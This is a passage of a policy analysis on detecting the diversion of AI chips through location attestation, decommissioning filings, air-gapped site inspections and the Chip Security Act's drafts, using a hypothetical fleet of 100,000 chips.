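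Some buyers of used chips would enroll them in the same checks, and those chips would soon start attesting again. If a quarter of retired chips were re-enrolled within 90 days, the other 15,000 a year would remain silent. That figure could range from 8,300 to 25,000, given a service life of four to six years and a re-enrolled share of zero to half.

How often chips fall silent depends on the age of the fleet. Only Nvidia's newest generations of chips can currently attest through its tool, so few should be due for retirement. A regulator who started counting now would see few chips fall silent for some years, then many more as the first large purchases reached the end of their service life.

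### How many chips smugglers take

In September 2026 CSET called the diversion of AI chips indisputable but said its exact volume "remains unknown". The available estimates of that volume are all large, but they differ.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For one, it listed alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips. It reduced this number to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that authorities and journalists had detected 25% of smuggled chips, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the plausible range for this detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

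For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors and, in ordinary periods, about 200 to 12,000 chips each. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. It ran both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and gave more weight to the one that started from alleged cases.

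The combined estimate was that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. The number of physical chips is lower because each newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent.

Epoch AI compares its result with estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter.

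| Estimate | Period | Central estimate, physical chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |

Their agreement is weaker support than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called the data patchy and likely unreliable, since sellers can claim to have any number of chips.

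Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. It puts the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest criminal case at about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 a chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 100,000 chips on the Malaysia–China route alone.

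Documented cases give much lower figures. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, together worth about $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought over about six months. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The largest case is against three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), it involves $2.5 billion of orders, and prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of the servers reached China. At $31,000 a chip, $510 million would be about 16,000 chips. No court has yet tested these allegations.

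Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which puts the world total at about 22 million. Its central estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is 480,000, or 2.2% of that total. If a fleet of 100,000 chips had the same base rate, smugglers would take about 2,200 a year.

Most of those chips probably left before anyone installed them, so they would never have attested. If 10% had attested at least once, smuggling would silence about 220 chips a year, or between 90 and 590 using Epoch AI's 90% range for the 2025 volume. The 10% is an assumption, but the true share is unlikely to be zero, because a smuggler facing an inspection may have to install the chips before moving them. One broker's $120 million order, for example, was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly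 installed.

The risk of smuggling also varies between owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If smugglers took nothing from those five, the smuggling rate among everyone else's chips would be more than three times the world average.

### A year in a fleet of 100,000 chips

The table below combines these figures for a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips of mixed ages. It counts chips that fall silent during the year and stay silent for more than 90 days, which leaves out restarts, short repairs and holiday closures. It assumes that owners must keep the reporting software installed. Under a voluntary system, chips whose owners removed the software could be the largest group.

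| Cause | Chips per year | Low to high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure and replacement | 450 | 160–970 | Measured at one site, from six replacements |
| Storage, delayed moves and insolvency | 3,000 | 1,000–6,000 | Assumed |
| Lawful move to an air-gapped site | 500 | 0–2,000 | Assumed |
| Retirement without prompt re-enrollment | 15,000 | 8,300–25,000 | Assumed |
| Diversion after at least one attestation | 220 | 90–590 | Estimated volume, assumed 10% share |

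Of the 19,170 silent chips, 18,950 have innocent causes and 220 have been diverted, so diversions make up about one in 87, or 1.1%. That share falls to about 0.3% with the lowest diversion figure and the highest innocent ones, and rises to about 6% with the highest diversion figure and the lowest innocent ones.

If all 100,000 chips are instead a year old and none is due for retirement, the number that go silent for innocent reasons drops to 3,950. The same 220 diversions then account for about one silent chip in 19. An investigator should therefore check a chip's age before using any average, and be more suspicious when a one-year-old chip goes silent than when a five-year-old one does.

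### How much diversion the total could hide

An owner could hide a fairly large number of diverted chips by recording them as broken. The central estimate for replacements is 450, but Delta's data are also compatible with 970. If the owner of all 100,000 chips had 450 real failures and claimed 970, the other 520 chips could be in China and the claim would still be consistent with the study.

A single shipment can be about that large. In June 2026 Malaysian customs announced that they had seized 72 servers containing AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the shipment contained 576. Adding those to 450 real failures would give 1,026, only slightly more than is consistent with Delta's data.

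If every innocent cause were at its high figure, 33,970 chips would fall silent in a year, about 15,000 more than the central estimate. A diversion of 15,000 chips could therefore go unnoticed in the total, which would still be within the range the assumptions allow. That is nearly as many as the roughly 16,000 chips in the $510 million of Super Micro servers.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the rates at which chips fall silent. If the regulator knew every rate exactly and chips fell silent independently, the number silent for innocent reasons would usually be within about 275 of 18,950. The average diversion of 220 chips would still be hard to detect, but a diversion of 15,000 would be obvious.

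The regulator could easily learn some of the missing rates. One year of records on 100,000 chips would contain about 75 times as many chip-years as the Delta study. If the regulator observed 450 replacements, the plausible range for the rate would shrink from 160–970 to about 410–490 a year per 100,000 chips. But owners who reported diverted chips as broken would raise the measured rate and make their own claims look normal. Counting the boards that manufacturers received would avoid this. If owners reported 600 warranty returns and manufacturers received 430 boards, the other 170 would need an explanation.

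Comparing owners would also help, because diversion is very uneven. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 alleged or missing chips on Epoch AI's list. An owner with 10,000 chips should replace about 45 a year at Delta's rate, or about 97 at the top of Delta's range. If that owner reported 576 broken chips, the claim would be implausible. The same number spread across 50 owners would be about 12 extra failures each, which few investigators would notice.

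## Chips that run in air-gapped data centers

In the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips, about 500 a year stop attesting their location because their owners lawfully move them to air-gapped sites. These chips keep computing, but an outside checker cannot distinguish them from chips in a storeroom. An owner who has diverted a chip can therefore claim that it was moved to an air-gapped site.

### Who runs chips offline

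An air gap makes it harder for intruders to get in and for secrets to leak. Armed forces and intelligence agencies isolate computers that handle classified material, and some financial institutions isolate their most sensitive systems. Some governments also want sovereign systems, which no foreign company can read, update or switch off from abroad. Google, for example, sells a version of its cloud that runs at the customer's site with no connection to Google or the internet.

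Trade associations say they cannot comply with the Chip Security Act because "many data centers operate in an 'air-gapped' environment", according to *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. The number of such data centers matters a good deal when interpreting a chip that stops attesting its location. If owners in the example fleet moved 5,000 chips a year to air-gapped sites instead of the assumed 500, an air gap would be a much more believable explanation.

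US agencies' classified data centers at home are mostly irrelevant here, because export controls concern chips that go abroad. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the act that its Republican co-sponsor offered in June for the annual defense bill, would not direct the Commerce Department to apply the rules to chips in the United States. The hard cases are foreign ministries, foreign banks and companies that run closed sites for them.

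Electricity use can show that an air-gapped data center is active. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would use up to about 7 megawatts. But electricity use would not show which chips were running, or whether they were the ones that had stopped attesting.

The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Chinese firms that rent computing power from overseas data centers. A genuine air gap would prevent them from doing this remotely, but they could still send someone with training data on disks to bring back the finished model. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, which here includes who controls the building and who supplies the computing jobs.

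### A verifier inside the site

If challenges from outside cannot reach the chips, a machine inside the site could send the challenges instead. In a hypothetical design, this local verifier would challenge each chip once a day, check the signed reply and store it in a file with the date. The verifier would sign the file, and a courier would take it to the regulator on a disk once a month. The courier could lose or delay the file but could not alter it without invalidating the signatures.

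The verifier would need its own copies of the firmware reference values and the list of revoked certificates. Those copies would go out of date between deliveries, so the verifier might accept a chip whose certificate the manufacturer had revoked the week before.

The regulator can check the signature on each chip's reply, but the date is harder to confirm because it comes from the verifier, which sits in the owner's building. Giving the site 30 random numbers on June 1, one for each day of the month, wouldn't remove the need to trust the verifier's clock. A dishonest owner could have a chip sign all 30 that afternoon and ship the chip elsewhere on June 2.

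The regulator could instead publish a new number every day. The site would receive it through an inward-facing data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. No chip could sign the June 20 number before June 20. But someone could keep a chip elsewhere for most of June, bring it back on the 30th and have it sign all the month's numbers then.

To prevent this, the site would have to send something out each day. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the day's records, would be enough. It is typically 64 characters long, so an employee could read it over the phone. Any later change to the records would change the hash, so the replies in them must have existed when the employee made the call. The regulator would then know to within about a day when each chip had signed its reply, without trusting the verifier's clock.

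A security officer might refuse even that, because the hash's 64 characters carry 256 bits, the length of a common type of encryption key. Someone could read out a stolen key instead of the hash, and the regulator would not notice until the month's records arrived and failed to match.

If nothing may leave the site between deliveries, the regulator has to trust a sealed verifier that has its own clock. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Avellar describes cameras in tamper-indicating containers that record nuclear material while no inspector is present. With monthly deliveries, the newest reply might be a day old when the regulator reads it and the oldest a month old. An owner who removed a chip just after a delivery would have about a month before the regulator found out.

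### A landmark inside the site

The local verifier would show that the chips were running, but not where. Adding a timer would turn it into a landmark server. If a chip answered in 0.1 ms, it would be within 10 km of the landmark if the signal traveled through fiber, or within 15 km if it traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. That would rule out a chip in another country answering through a long private cable.

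The measurement shows only that the chips are near the landmark. If someone moved the chips and the landmark across a border and reinstalled them together, the chips would still answer in 0.1 ms, so the regulator needs separate evidence of where the landmark is.

A satellite receiver could supply the inside landmark's position, but IAPS considers GPS easier to falsify than delay-based measurements, and the owner controls the antenna. Landmarks outside could time the one inside, but a machine connected to both networks would bridge the air gap. An inspector could fix the landmark to the building and seal it, but the daily measurements would then depend on the latest inspection of the seal. If that was six months ago, today's reading shows only that a chip is close to a machine that was in the right building at that time.

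The regulator also has to trust whoever operates the landmark, because an adversary who controls one can falsify the timings directly, as Avellar warns. Avellar would have chip manufacturers set up the landmark network, while CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. At a closed site, either would need the data center operator's permission to enter the room.

Both the verifier and the landmark also depend on the chips' keys remaining secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security issue for chips that attest their location. An owner working in private would have plenty of time to try to extract a key.

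### Inventories and certification by the operator

An inventory needs no network connection, because someone goes through the racks and records every serial number. BIS already requires inventories from some foreign data centers that it has approved in advance, called Data Center Validated End Users. According to Avellar, they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For other buyers, BIS mostly has records of what exporters shipped, which don't show which chips are still there.

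If the owner's staff do the counting, the inventory proves only that the owner reported those serial numbers. An outside inspector's count is stronger evidence, although labels can be false. Avellar suggests confirming a chip's label by powering the chip on and asking it to attest, which would also work offline. The inspector could bring a fresh random number, have the chip sign it on the spot and leave with a printout of the reply. That would establish both the chip's identity and its location, at least for that day.

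If air-gapped chips are counted every six months, a chip that disappears on a random day goes unnoticed for three months on average and six at most. For a connected chip, a rule that flags three missed attestations in a row would catch the disappearance in about three days.

Certification requires even less of the site. The operator signs a statement that all the chips are accounted for, and nobody from outside inspects them. The operator may have last checked the chips some time before signing. The statement's value depends on whether the operator is honest, counted carefully and would suffer for lying. A large US cloud company caught lying could lose contracts and export privileges, but a shell company that plans to close next month risks almost nothing.

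### What the Chip Security Act would allow

The original bill of May 2025 would have required chips to be "outfitted with" a location verification mechanism. The draft of July 15, 2025 changed this to "secured by", so that an audit of the building could count. That draft lists on-site audits or inventories, certification, ping-based checks, and any other mechanism that Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence.

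Only a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary could certify, and it would have to show that it kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of the chips. A US company running a closed data center for the Japanese government might qualify, but a Japanese ministry running its own chips would not. The ministry would probably have to admit auditors, which is the most intrusive option and would fall on the operators with the strongest reasons for secrecy.

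The committee's March 2026 version kept the clause on audits and inventories word for word, as Rehman's quotations show. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarizes the possible mechanisms in that version as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The mechanism would now have to show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", rather than confirm where the chip is.

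| Version | What the mechanism must establish | Main options for an air-gapped site | What has to be reported to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 draft | The chip's location | Audit or inventory; certification by a US-headquartered company in continuous control | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering |
| March 2026 committee text | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Audit or inventory; legal attestation | Any failure to confirm that the chip has not been diverted, after reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism |
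| June 2026 amendment | The same | Audit or inventory; attestation by a US-headquartered company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable | The same, but Commerce could choose not to require it |

Huizenga's amendment appears to let a trusted foreign ministry sign for its own chips, but the same sentence requires a US-headquartered company to control the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could read that condition as applying only when a US company signs, or as applying to every signer. If it applies to every signer, the ministry gains very little from being allowed to sign.

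The Senate's version of the defense bill included the Chip Security Act by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) still listed inspections and company attestations as alternatives to pings.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers the trade associations by pointing to these alternatives, and its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that audits protect air-gapped data centers. This is a good reply to the claim that such sites could not comply, but it doesn't show that every alternative would detect diversion. CSET judged methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), an interview about that work, CSET's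 researchers say only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently qualify. If BIS adopted their criteria, an air-gapped site could use only physical inspections.

### An air gap declared too late

Suppose the company near Kuala Lumpur has 1,000 chips that stop attesting on a Monday. The three-miss rule flags them on Wednesday, and BIS writes to the company. Two weeks later the company replies that it has moved the chips to an air-gapped site for a government customer and cannot discuss the details.

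The story may be true, and the notice may have come late because the company thought the customer's secrecy rules forbade an earlier one, or because nobody told the export compliance staff. But a company that had sold the chips to a smuggler could send the same letter, and it would have had two weeks to choose an explanation that no remote check could disprove.

How suspicious BIS should be of an owner who declares an air gap only after BIS asks depends on how often honest owners do the same. In the example fleet, owners lawfully move 500 chips a year to air-gapped sites, and smugglers take 220 that had attested. Suppose the owners of 30% of the diverted chips, or 66, claim an air gap after BIS asks. If no rule requires advance notice and honest owners also wait until BIS asks, 566 chips have late declarations, and about 12% of them are diverted. If a rule requires advance notice and honest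 owners give it for 90% of their chips, only 50 lawful chips have late declarations, so the 66 diverted chips make up about 57% of all chips declared late.

The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two explanations, shows the same change. Without the rule, a late declaration is 0.3 times as likely for a diverted chip as for one lawfully moved to an air-gapped site (30% against 100%). With the rule, it is three times as likely (30% against 10%). The percentages are assumptions, but they show why a deadline that honest owners can easily meet makes a late declaration more suspicious.

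Smugglers would adapt by declaring some diverted chips in advance. If they did so for half of those 66 chips, 33 of the 483 chips declared in advance would be diverted, or about 7%. Early declarations therefore still need to be checked.

An inspected move would start while the chips were still attesting. The company would declare the new site, the serial numbers and the moving date, and an inspector would confirm that the building existed and had enough power. After the move, the inspector would return with fresh random numbers for the chips to sign. BIS would then know where the chips were on that day and would expect them to stop attesting afterward.

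An inspection after a late declaration can establish almost as much as one after an early declaration. If all 1,000 chips sign a challenge at the new site, BIS knows they have not disappeared, but it still doesn't know where they spent the previous weeks. If the company refuses entry, BIS has only the company's letter. A late declaration with an inspection is therefore better evidence than an early declaration without one.

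The timing can also have legal consequences. Under the July 2025 draft, a license holder who learned from the letter that the chips were not at their approved address would have to report it promptly, even if the chips were still in Malaysia. Under the later versions, the test is whether the mechanism can confirm that the chips have not reached a destination of concern, and Commerce would allow reasonable time to check.

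An owner could properly declare a move, pass the inspection and divert the chips the next day. If the next inspection is six months away, the diversion could go unnoticed for about 60 times as long as the three-miss rule would allow. Monthly records from a trusted local verifier would reduce that to about one month.

### Secrecy and the regulator's reply

Operators of closed sites have good reasons to object to location checks. A list of serial numbers and addresses shows how much computing power a ministry has and where an enemy could attack it, and successive lists show how fast that computing power is growing. A foreign inspector may see other parts of the site besides the racks. Anything that carries records out could also carry secrets, and hackers who broke into a central registry could learn about many sites at once.

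Ping-based checks would reveal less than on-site inspections. Scher and Thiergart note that remote attestation doesn't require physical access and may disclose only a chip's general location. Air-gapped sites can't use it, so the remaining methods either bring people into the building or rely on the operator's word.

A regulator can reply that it needs to know where the chips are, not what they compute. The buyer also knew the conditions when it chose to import controlled equipment. If secrecy excused owners from every check, smugglers could avoid checks by claiming to have a secret customer.

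Some compromises would limit what the regulator learns. BIS could hold a list of 1,000 serial numbers under a code name, while an inspector with security clearance kept the address. After each visit, the inspector would report only whether all 1,000 chips were present. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce vary the mechanism by region and party, so Commerce could accept such an arrangement from a close ally and insist on its own inspectors elsewhere. The amendment would also require Commerce to explain how the rules apply in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data.

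The inspector's nationality would probably be the hardest thing to agree on. A ministry would prefer someone from its own government, but BIS would then depend on that government to report a diversion. That might work if a private company had stolen the chips, but not if the government had arranged the diversion itself.

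## Decommissioning filings by the owner

An owner taking a chip out of service would file a notice with a regulator or registry saying that the chip is out of use, why, and where it is going. Like declaring an air-gapped site in advance, this would explain the chip's silence before it starts. Retirement, storage and repair cause about 96% of the silences in the example fleet of 100,000 chips, so honest filings could explain nearly all of them. But a smuggler can file too, so a filing is only useful if somebody can check it later.

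### What owners must report today

US export rules mostly concern transactions. The general recordkeeping rule, 15 C.F.R. § 762.2(a), covers documents such as contracts, correspondence and financial records, and Avellar notes that it does not include inventory logs. It would therefore not require the company near Kuala Lumpur to record that one of its eight chips has left the rack.

Data Center Validated End Users have to do more, including reporting twice a year, and comparing two reports can reveal a loss. If a site lists 1,000 chips in January and 940 in July, at least 60 have left the site, but the totals don't show whether they were destroyed or smuggled.

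Newer duties also focus on the arrival of chips. BIS's November 2026 rule exempts chips going to US-headquartered companies from its new country-based license requirements if those companies meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). According to the same article, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A fall in power use might be a sign that chips have left a site, but switching them off would reduce it just as much.

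BIS may also learn of a resale from a license application. Its licensing rules cover transfers within a foreign country, so one Malaysian company selling chips to another may need a license, and the application would name the buyer. An owner who shreds a chip in its own building is not transferring it, so it has no reason to apply.

### What the Chip Security Act would add

The original House bill of May 2025 limited its reporting duty to chips that were misplaced, diverted or tampered with. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft from that August, had the same limit. Neither reporting clause mentions chip retirement.

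Retiring a chip could still incidentally trigger a report if the chip moves. A chip sent to a disposal firm across town, for example, is no longer at the address in the license application, and a license holder who learns of this would have to report it. If the owner shreds the chip on site or leaves it on a shelf in the same building, there is no change of location to report.

The August draft also places the reporting duty on whoever holds the export license or other authorization, which may be a server maker or distributor rather than the company that runs the chips. The owner near Kuala Lumpur, who knows best what happened to the eighth chip, might not have to report anything.

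The committee's version of March 2026 comes closer to covering chips that stop responding. It requires a report whenever diversion can't be ruled out, which under a ping-based mechanism would eventually apply to every silent chip, whatever the cause. But the provision that Rehman quotes has no procedure for retiring a chip from the checks, so on a literal reading a shredded chip would fail them forever. Commerce would need to write such a procedure into its regulations, and a decommissioning filing is an obvious candidate.

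Commerce might have the power to require a decommissioning filing. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would let it demand the information it needs for its optional record of chip locations and end users. It could demand this from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. A data center operator probably falls under "physical security" or "oversight", but a disposal firm that only shreds chips is harder to fit into the list. Under the August 2025 draft, Commerce could have demanded information only from license holders, and the drafters had left a bracketed question about what record they meant.

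Violating the resulting regulations would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export control statute. If Commerce used these powers to require decommissioning filings, an owner who did not file would risk the penalties for an export violation, even if nobody could prove where the chip went.

### From a sentence to a form

The IAPS design outline makes the clearest proposal for decommissioning filings. Reports of resale and decommissioning would account for periods when chips are legitimately offline, but the outline does not specify what the reports should contain or when they are due.

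The hypothetical form below is for the eighth chip near Kuala Lumpur, which in this example has developed a memory fault.

| Field | Example entry | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Serial number and the fingerprint of the chip's certificate | Manufacturer's production records |
| Last attestation | March 3, 09:14 | The checker's own log |
| Reason | Returned to manufacturer | Later events, which depend on the reason |
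| Date of the event | March 3 | Last attestation; date the registry received the filing |
| Next holder | The manufacturer's repair center in Singapore | The repair center's receiving records |
| Storage site | None | Warehouse records, or a visit |
| Expected return | April 15, as a repaired or replacement chip | The next valid attestation |
| Disposal firm | None | The firm's certificate and intake records |

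The registry should fill in the first two fields itself, using the chip the owner selects from a list and the last attestation in the registry's log. The owner then supplies only the date of the event, which makes contradictions easy to see, such as a chip reported as burned out on March 3 that signed a fresh challenge on March 5.

Choosing from a list also prevents typing errors. The example fleet retires 20,000 chips a year, so if owners entered the wrong identity for 1% of them, 200 chips would stop attesting without a filing, almost as many as the 220 that smugglers take. In most of these cases, the chip named by mistake would still be attesting. The registry could therefore look for sites where one chip has stopped attesting without a filing and another is still attesting despite one, and ask the owner whether it had confused the two.

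The next holder should have to confirm the transfer. The seller would remain responsible for the chip until the buyer or repair center accepts it in the registry. Otherwise, an owner could name a respectable company that has never heard of the chip. Requiring confirmation means that a false filing needs a second party willing to lie, but a smuggler can set up a shell company for this purpose, so the regulator still has to check whether the recipient is a real business.

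Naming the buyer could also affect who is liable later. According to Avellar, Nvidia and server builders are not currently responsible for what happens after distributors or resellers sell chips on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. An exporter that sees warning signs in a transaction must ask questions, and it may not deliberately avoid information. If a registry showed a seller that its last three customers had all bought chips and then vanished, the seller would find it harder to claim that a fourth sale to the same people looked normal.

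If a chip moves, the filing could include the shipment's tracking number. Avellar proposes comparing carrier data, air waybills and warehouse receiving reports for a sample of exported chips. The same documents exist for many chips sent for storage or repair. People can forge these documents, so Avellar expects such checks to work mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. A forger would still have to make the weight, date and destination match across records kept by different companies.

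Officials would need to automate some of the review because there would be so many filings. The example fleet would generate about 24,000 entries a year, from 20,000 retirements, 3,000 chips going into storage, 500 moving to air-gapped sites and 450 failing. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take 6,000 hours, or more than three people working full time. The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version of the Chip Security Act, which required no such filings, to cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Avellar suggests that BIS build an online platform where AI language models would do much of the document review. Most entries on this form wouldn't need a language model, since a database could check them by comparing two dates.

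### What each reason predicts

Each reason for taking a chip out of service implies that something else should happen later. If the owner has to choose from a fixed list of reasons, the registry can set a reminder for that event.

| Reason | What should happen next | Source of confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The chip attests again by its return date | The chip's signature |
| Returned to manufacturer | The board arrives, and a repaired or replacement chip comes back | The manufacturer's records |
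| Sold | The buyer accepts the transfer and enrolls the chip | The buyer, then the chip's signature |
| Moved to an air-gapped site | An inspector finds the chip and has it sign a challenge | The inspector |
| Scrapped | A disposal firm destroys the chip and issues a certificate | The disposal firm |
| Lost or stolen | The owner reports it to the police and perhaps an insurer | The police or insurer |

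"Stored" is the easiest reason to test. If owners file storage notices for 1,000 chips and 950 attest again by the dates the owners gave, investigators can concentrate on the other 50. Those may still be in storage, since a construction delay can keep chips in a warehouse for months. Owners should be able to extend the date, but if extensions require no evidence, an owner could report a diverted chip as stored indefinitely. The registry could require the chip to sign a fresh challenge before each extension, which would mean briefly installing it in a connected server.

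An owner's claim to have returned a chip to the manufacturer is also fairly easy to check, because the manufacturer keeps its own records and has little reason to help the owner lie.

"Scrapped" is the weakest reason an owner can give for a chip's silence, because a scrapped chip will never attest again, and a chip in a cut-off Chinese data center may not either. Even ten years of silence would fit both explanations equally well. One valid reply would disprove the filing, unless someone had extracted the key, but a careful smuggler would never let the chip send one. The filing therefore depends almost entirely on the certificate of destruction, which comes from a firm that the owner chose.

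A smuggler who had to give a reason would probably choose "scrapped", or "moved to an air-gapped site" if an inspector was unlikely to visit. Regulators could look for false filings by comparing owners. If most owners of two-year-old chips report scrapping 1% of them and one reports 15%, that owner needs to explain the difference, which may have an innocent cause such as a flood.

An owner might change the reason it gave for a chip's silence, for example by filing "stored" in March, missing the September return date and then filing "scrapped". This is often innocent, because companies do throw away spares they never used. But a scrapped chip is not expected to attest again, so its continued silence can't show that the new filing is false. The registry should therefore keep the first filing and promptly ask for a certificate that the chip was scrapped.

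A false decommissioning filing can hide a chip that has not moved. According to The Vanguard USA, the new BIS rule sets the license threshold for data centers that sell remote computing to Chinese companies at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Suppose a data center rents 900 chips as powerful as the H100 to a Chinese company. It could keep all 900 running for that customer in the same racks but report 200 as scrapped and block their attestations with a firewall. Its records would then show 700 chips, which is below the threshold.

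### Before the silence or after the question

Suppose an owner files on March 1 that it will retire 100 chips on March 10. The regulator then has nine days, while the chips are still attesting, to ask for photographs, call the disposal firm, or arrange for someone to watch the shredding. If the owner first reports the retirement on March 25, in answer to a letter from BIS, the chips may already be gone and the regulator can check only the remaining evidence.

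An owner who files only after receiving a letter from BIS can also fit the explanation to the evidence in the letter, whereas one who files in advance doesn't know which chips BIS will look at or what else it has noticed. For example, if BIS writes that one chip has stopped attesting while the other seven in its server still do, the owner knows not to blame a power cut. BIS would do better to ask what happened to the chip and withhold the rest of its information.

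When a rule requires advance notice and honest owners can easily give it, a late filing is more suspicious. This is true of planned retirements as well as air-gap declarations, but not of breakdowns, which nobody can announce in advance. Under the rule that flags three missed daily checks, a chip that fails on Monday morning before its check triggers an inquiry on Wednesday. An owner that monitors its servers could report the failure on Tuesday, after the first missed check but before the inquiry. A sensible rule might require a week's notice for planned retirements and a report within two days for failures. For failures, the regulator would compare the filing date with the date of its inquiry rather than the date of the last attestation.

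The registry has to record when it receives each filing, since an owner can write any date on a form. A notice should also expire if the chip is still attesting a week after its announced retirement. Otherwise a dishonest owner with 1,000 chips could announce every month that all of them were about to retire, and any chip that later disappeared would have an advance filing. If 980 of those notices expire and the other 20 chips go silent, the 20 matching notices are little evidence that the owner planned to retire those chips.

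Even an honest-looking advance filing is, on its own, weak evidence against diversion. Smugglers usually know when they will move a chip, so they can meet a notice requirement more reliably than an owner whose chip burns out overnight. A late filing doesn't prove diversion either, because companies lose paperwork, and the engineer who removed the chip may never have heard of the registry. Either filing records only what the owner claimed and when. "Combining timeouts, filings and certificates" works out how much each filing should change the probability of diversion.

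### The European Union's missing vehicles

No government has run a decommissioning registry for AI chips, but European countries have long had one for cars. Under the EU's End-of-Life Vehicles Directive, adopted in 2000, an owner takes a worn-out car to an authorized treatment facility. The facility issues a certificate of destruction, which member states must require before removing the car from the register. In theory, the register then shows which cars are still in use and which have been destroyed.

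In practice, many cars leave the records without a certificate or a recorded export. When the European Commission proposed replacing the directive in July 2023, it estimated that about 3.5 million vehicles a year disappear this way, and that more than six million a year reach the end of their life. Analysts estimate the number of missing vehicles by taking those that have left the national fleets and subtracting those with a recorded destruction or export.

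The Commission's explanations for the 3.5 million missing cars resemble the ones for silent chips. Unauthorized dismantlers break up some of the cars for parts and issue no certificate. Traders export others as used cars, sometimes when the vehicles are really waste, and the export is never recorded in the register. Member states have also been poor at sharing registration data, so a car can move from one country's register to another's without anyone connecting the two records. Some of the missing cars are therefore still on the road, perhaps lawfully. The chips that Megaspeed imported but Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites pose the same problem, because the number missing doesn't show what happened to them.

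The certificate requirement works for owners who want their cars scrapped properly, but it does little about owners who sell their cars to strangers for cash. Several member states also let owners take a car off the road temporarily without a certificate, which is useful for cars driven only in summer, but a car can leave the country while its record still shows it as temporarily off the road. A chip registry would have the same weakness if it required certificates for scrapped chips but accepted storage notices with no end date.

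The Commission proposed to connect national registers, make certificates digital, distinguish used cars from waste more clearly, and allow only roadworthy used cars to be exported. Most of these changes concern cars that leave by a route other than an authorized treatment facility. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on a new regulation in December 2025.

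Regulators can't simply apply the rate at which cars go missing to chips. An old car may be worth a few hundred euros, while some retired AI chips would still fetch thousands of dollars, so the temptation to divert a chip is greater. Car owners also have a reason to keep the register correct, since in many countries they owe tax or insurance until they deregister the vehicle. The owner of a dead chip would owe nothing by leaving it on the register, unless the regulator penalized unexplained silence. Chip owners are easier to contact, though, because a few thousand companies own most AI chips, while hundreds of millions of people own cars.

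## Certificates of destruction from disposal firms

An owner who reports a chip as scrapped will usually have only one supporting document, a certificate of destruction from the firm that took the equipment away. Disposal firms, also called IT asset disposition (ITAD) companies, collect retired computers, wipe them, and resell, recycle or destroy them. Their customers mostly worry about data leaking from old drives and penalties for dumping toxic waste. A certificate can truthfully state that a server's data was destroyed and its toxic waste was disposed of legally, even if the server's AI chips are being sold.

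### One server's route through the firm

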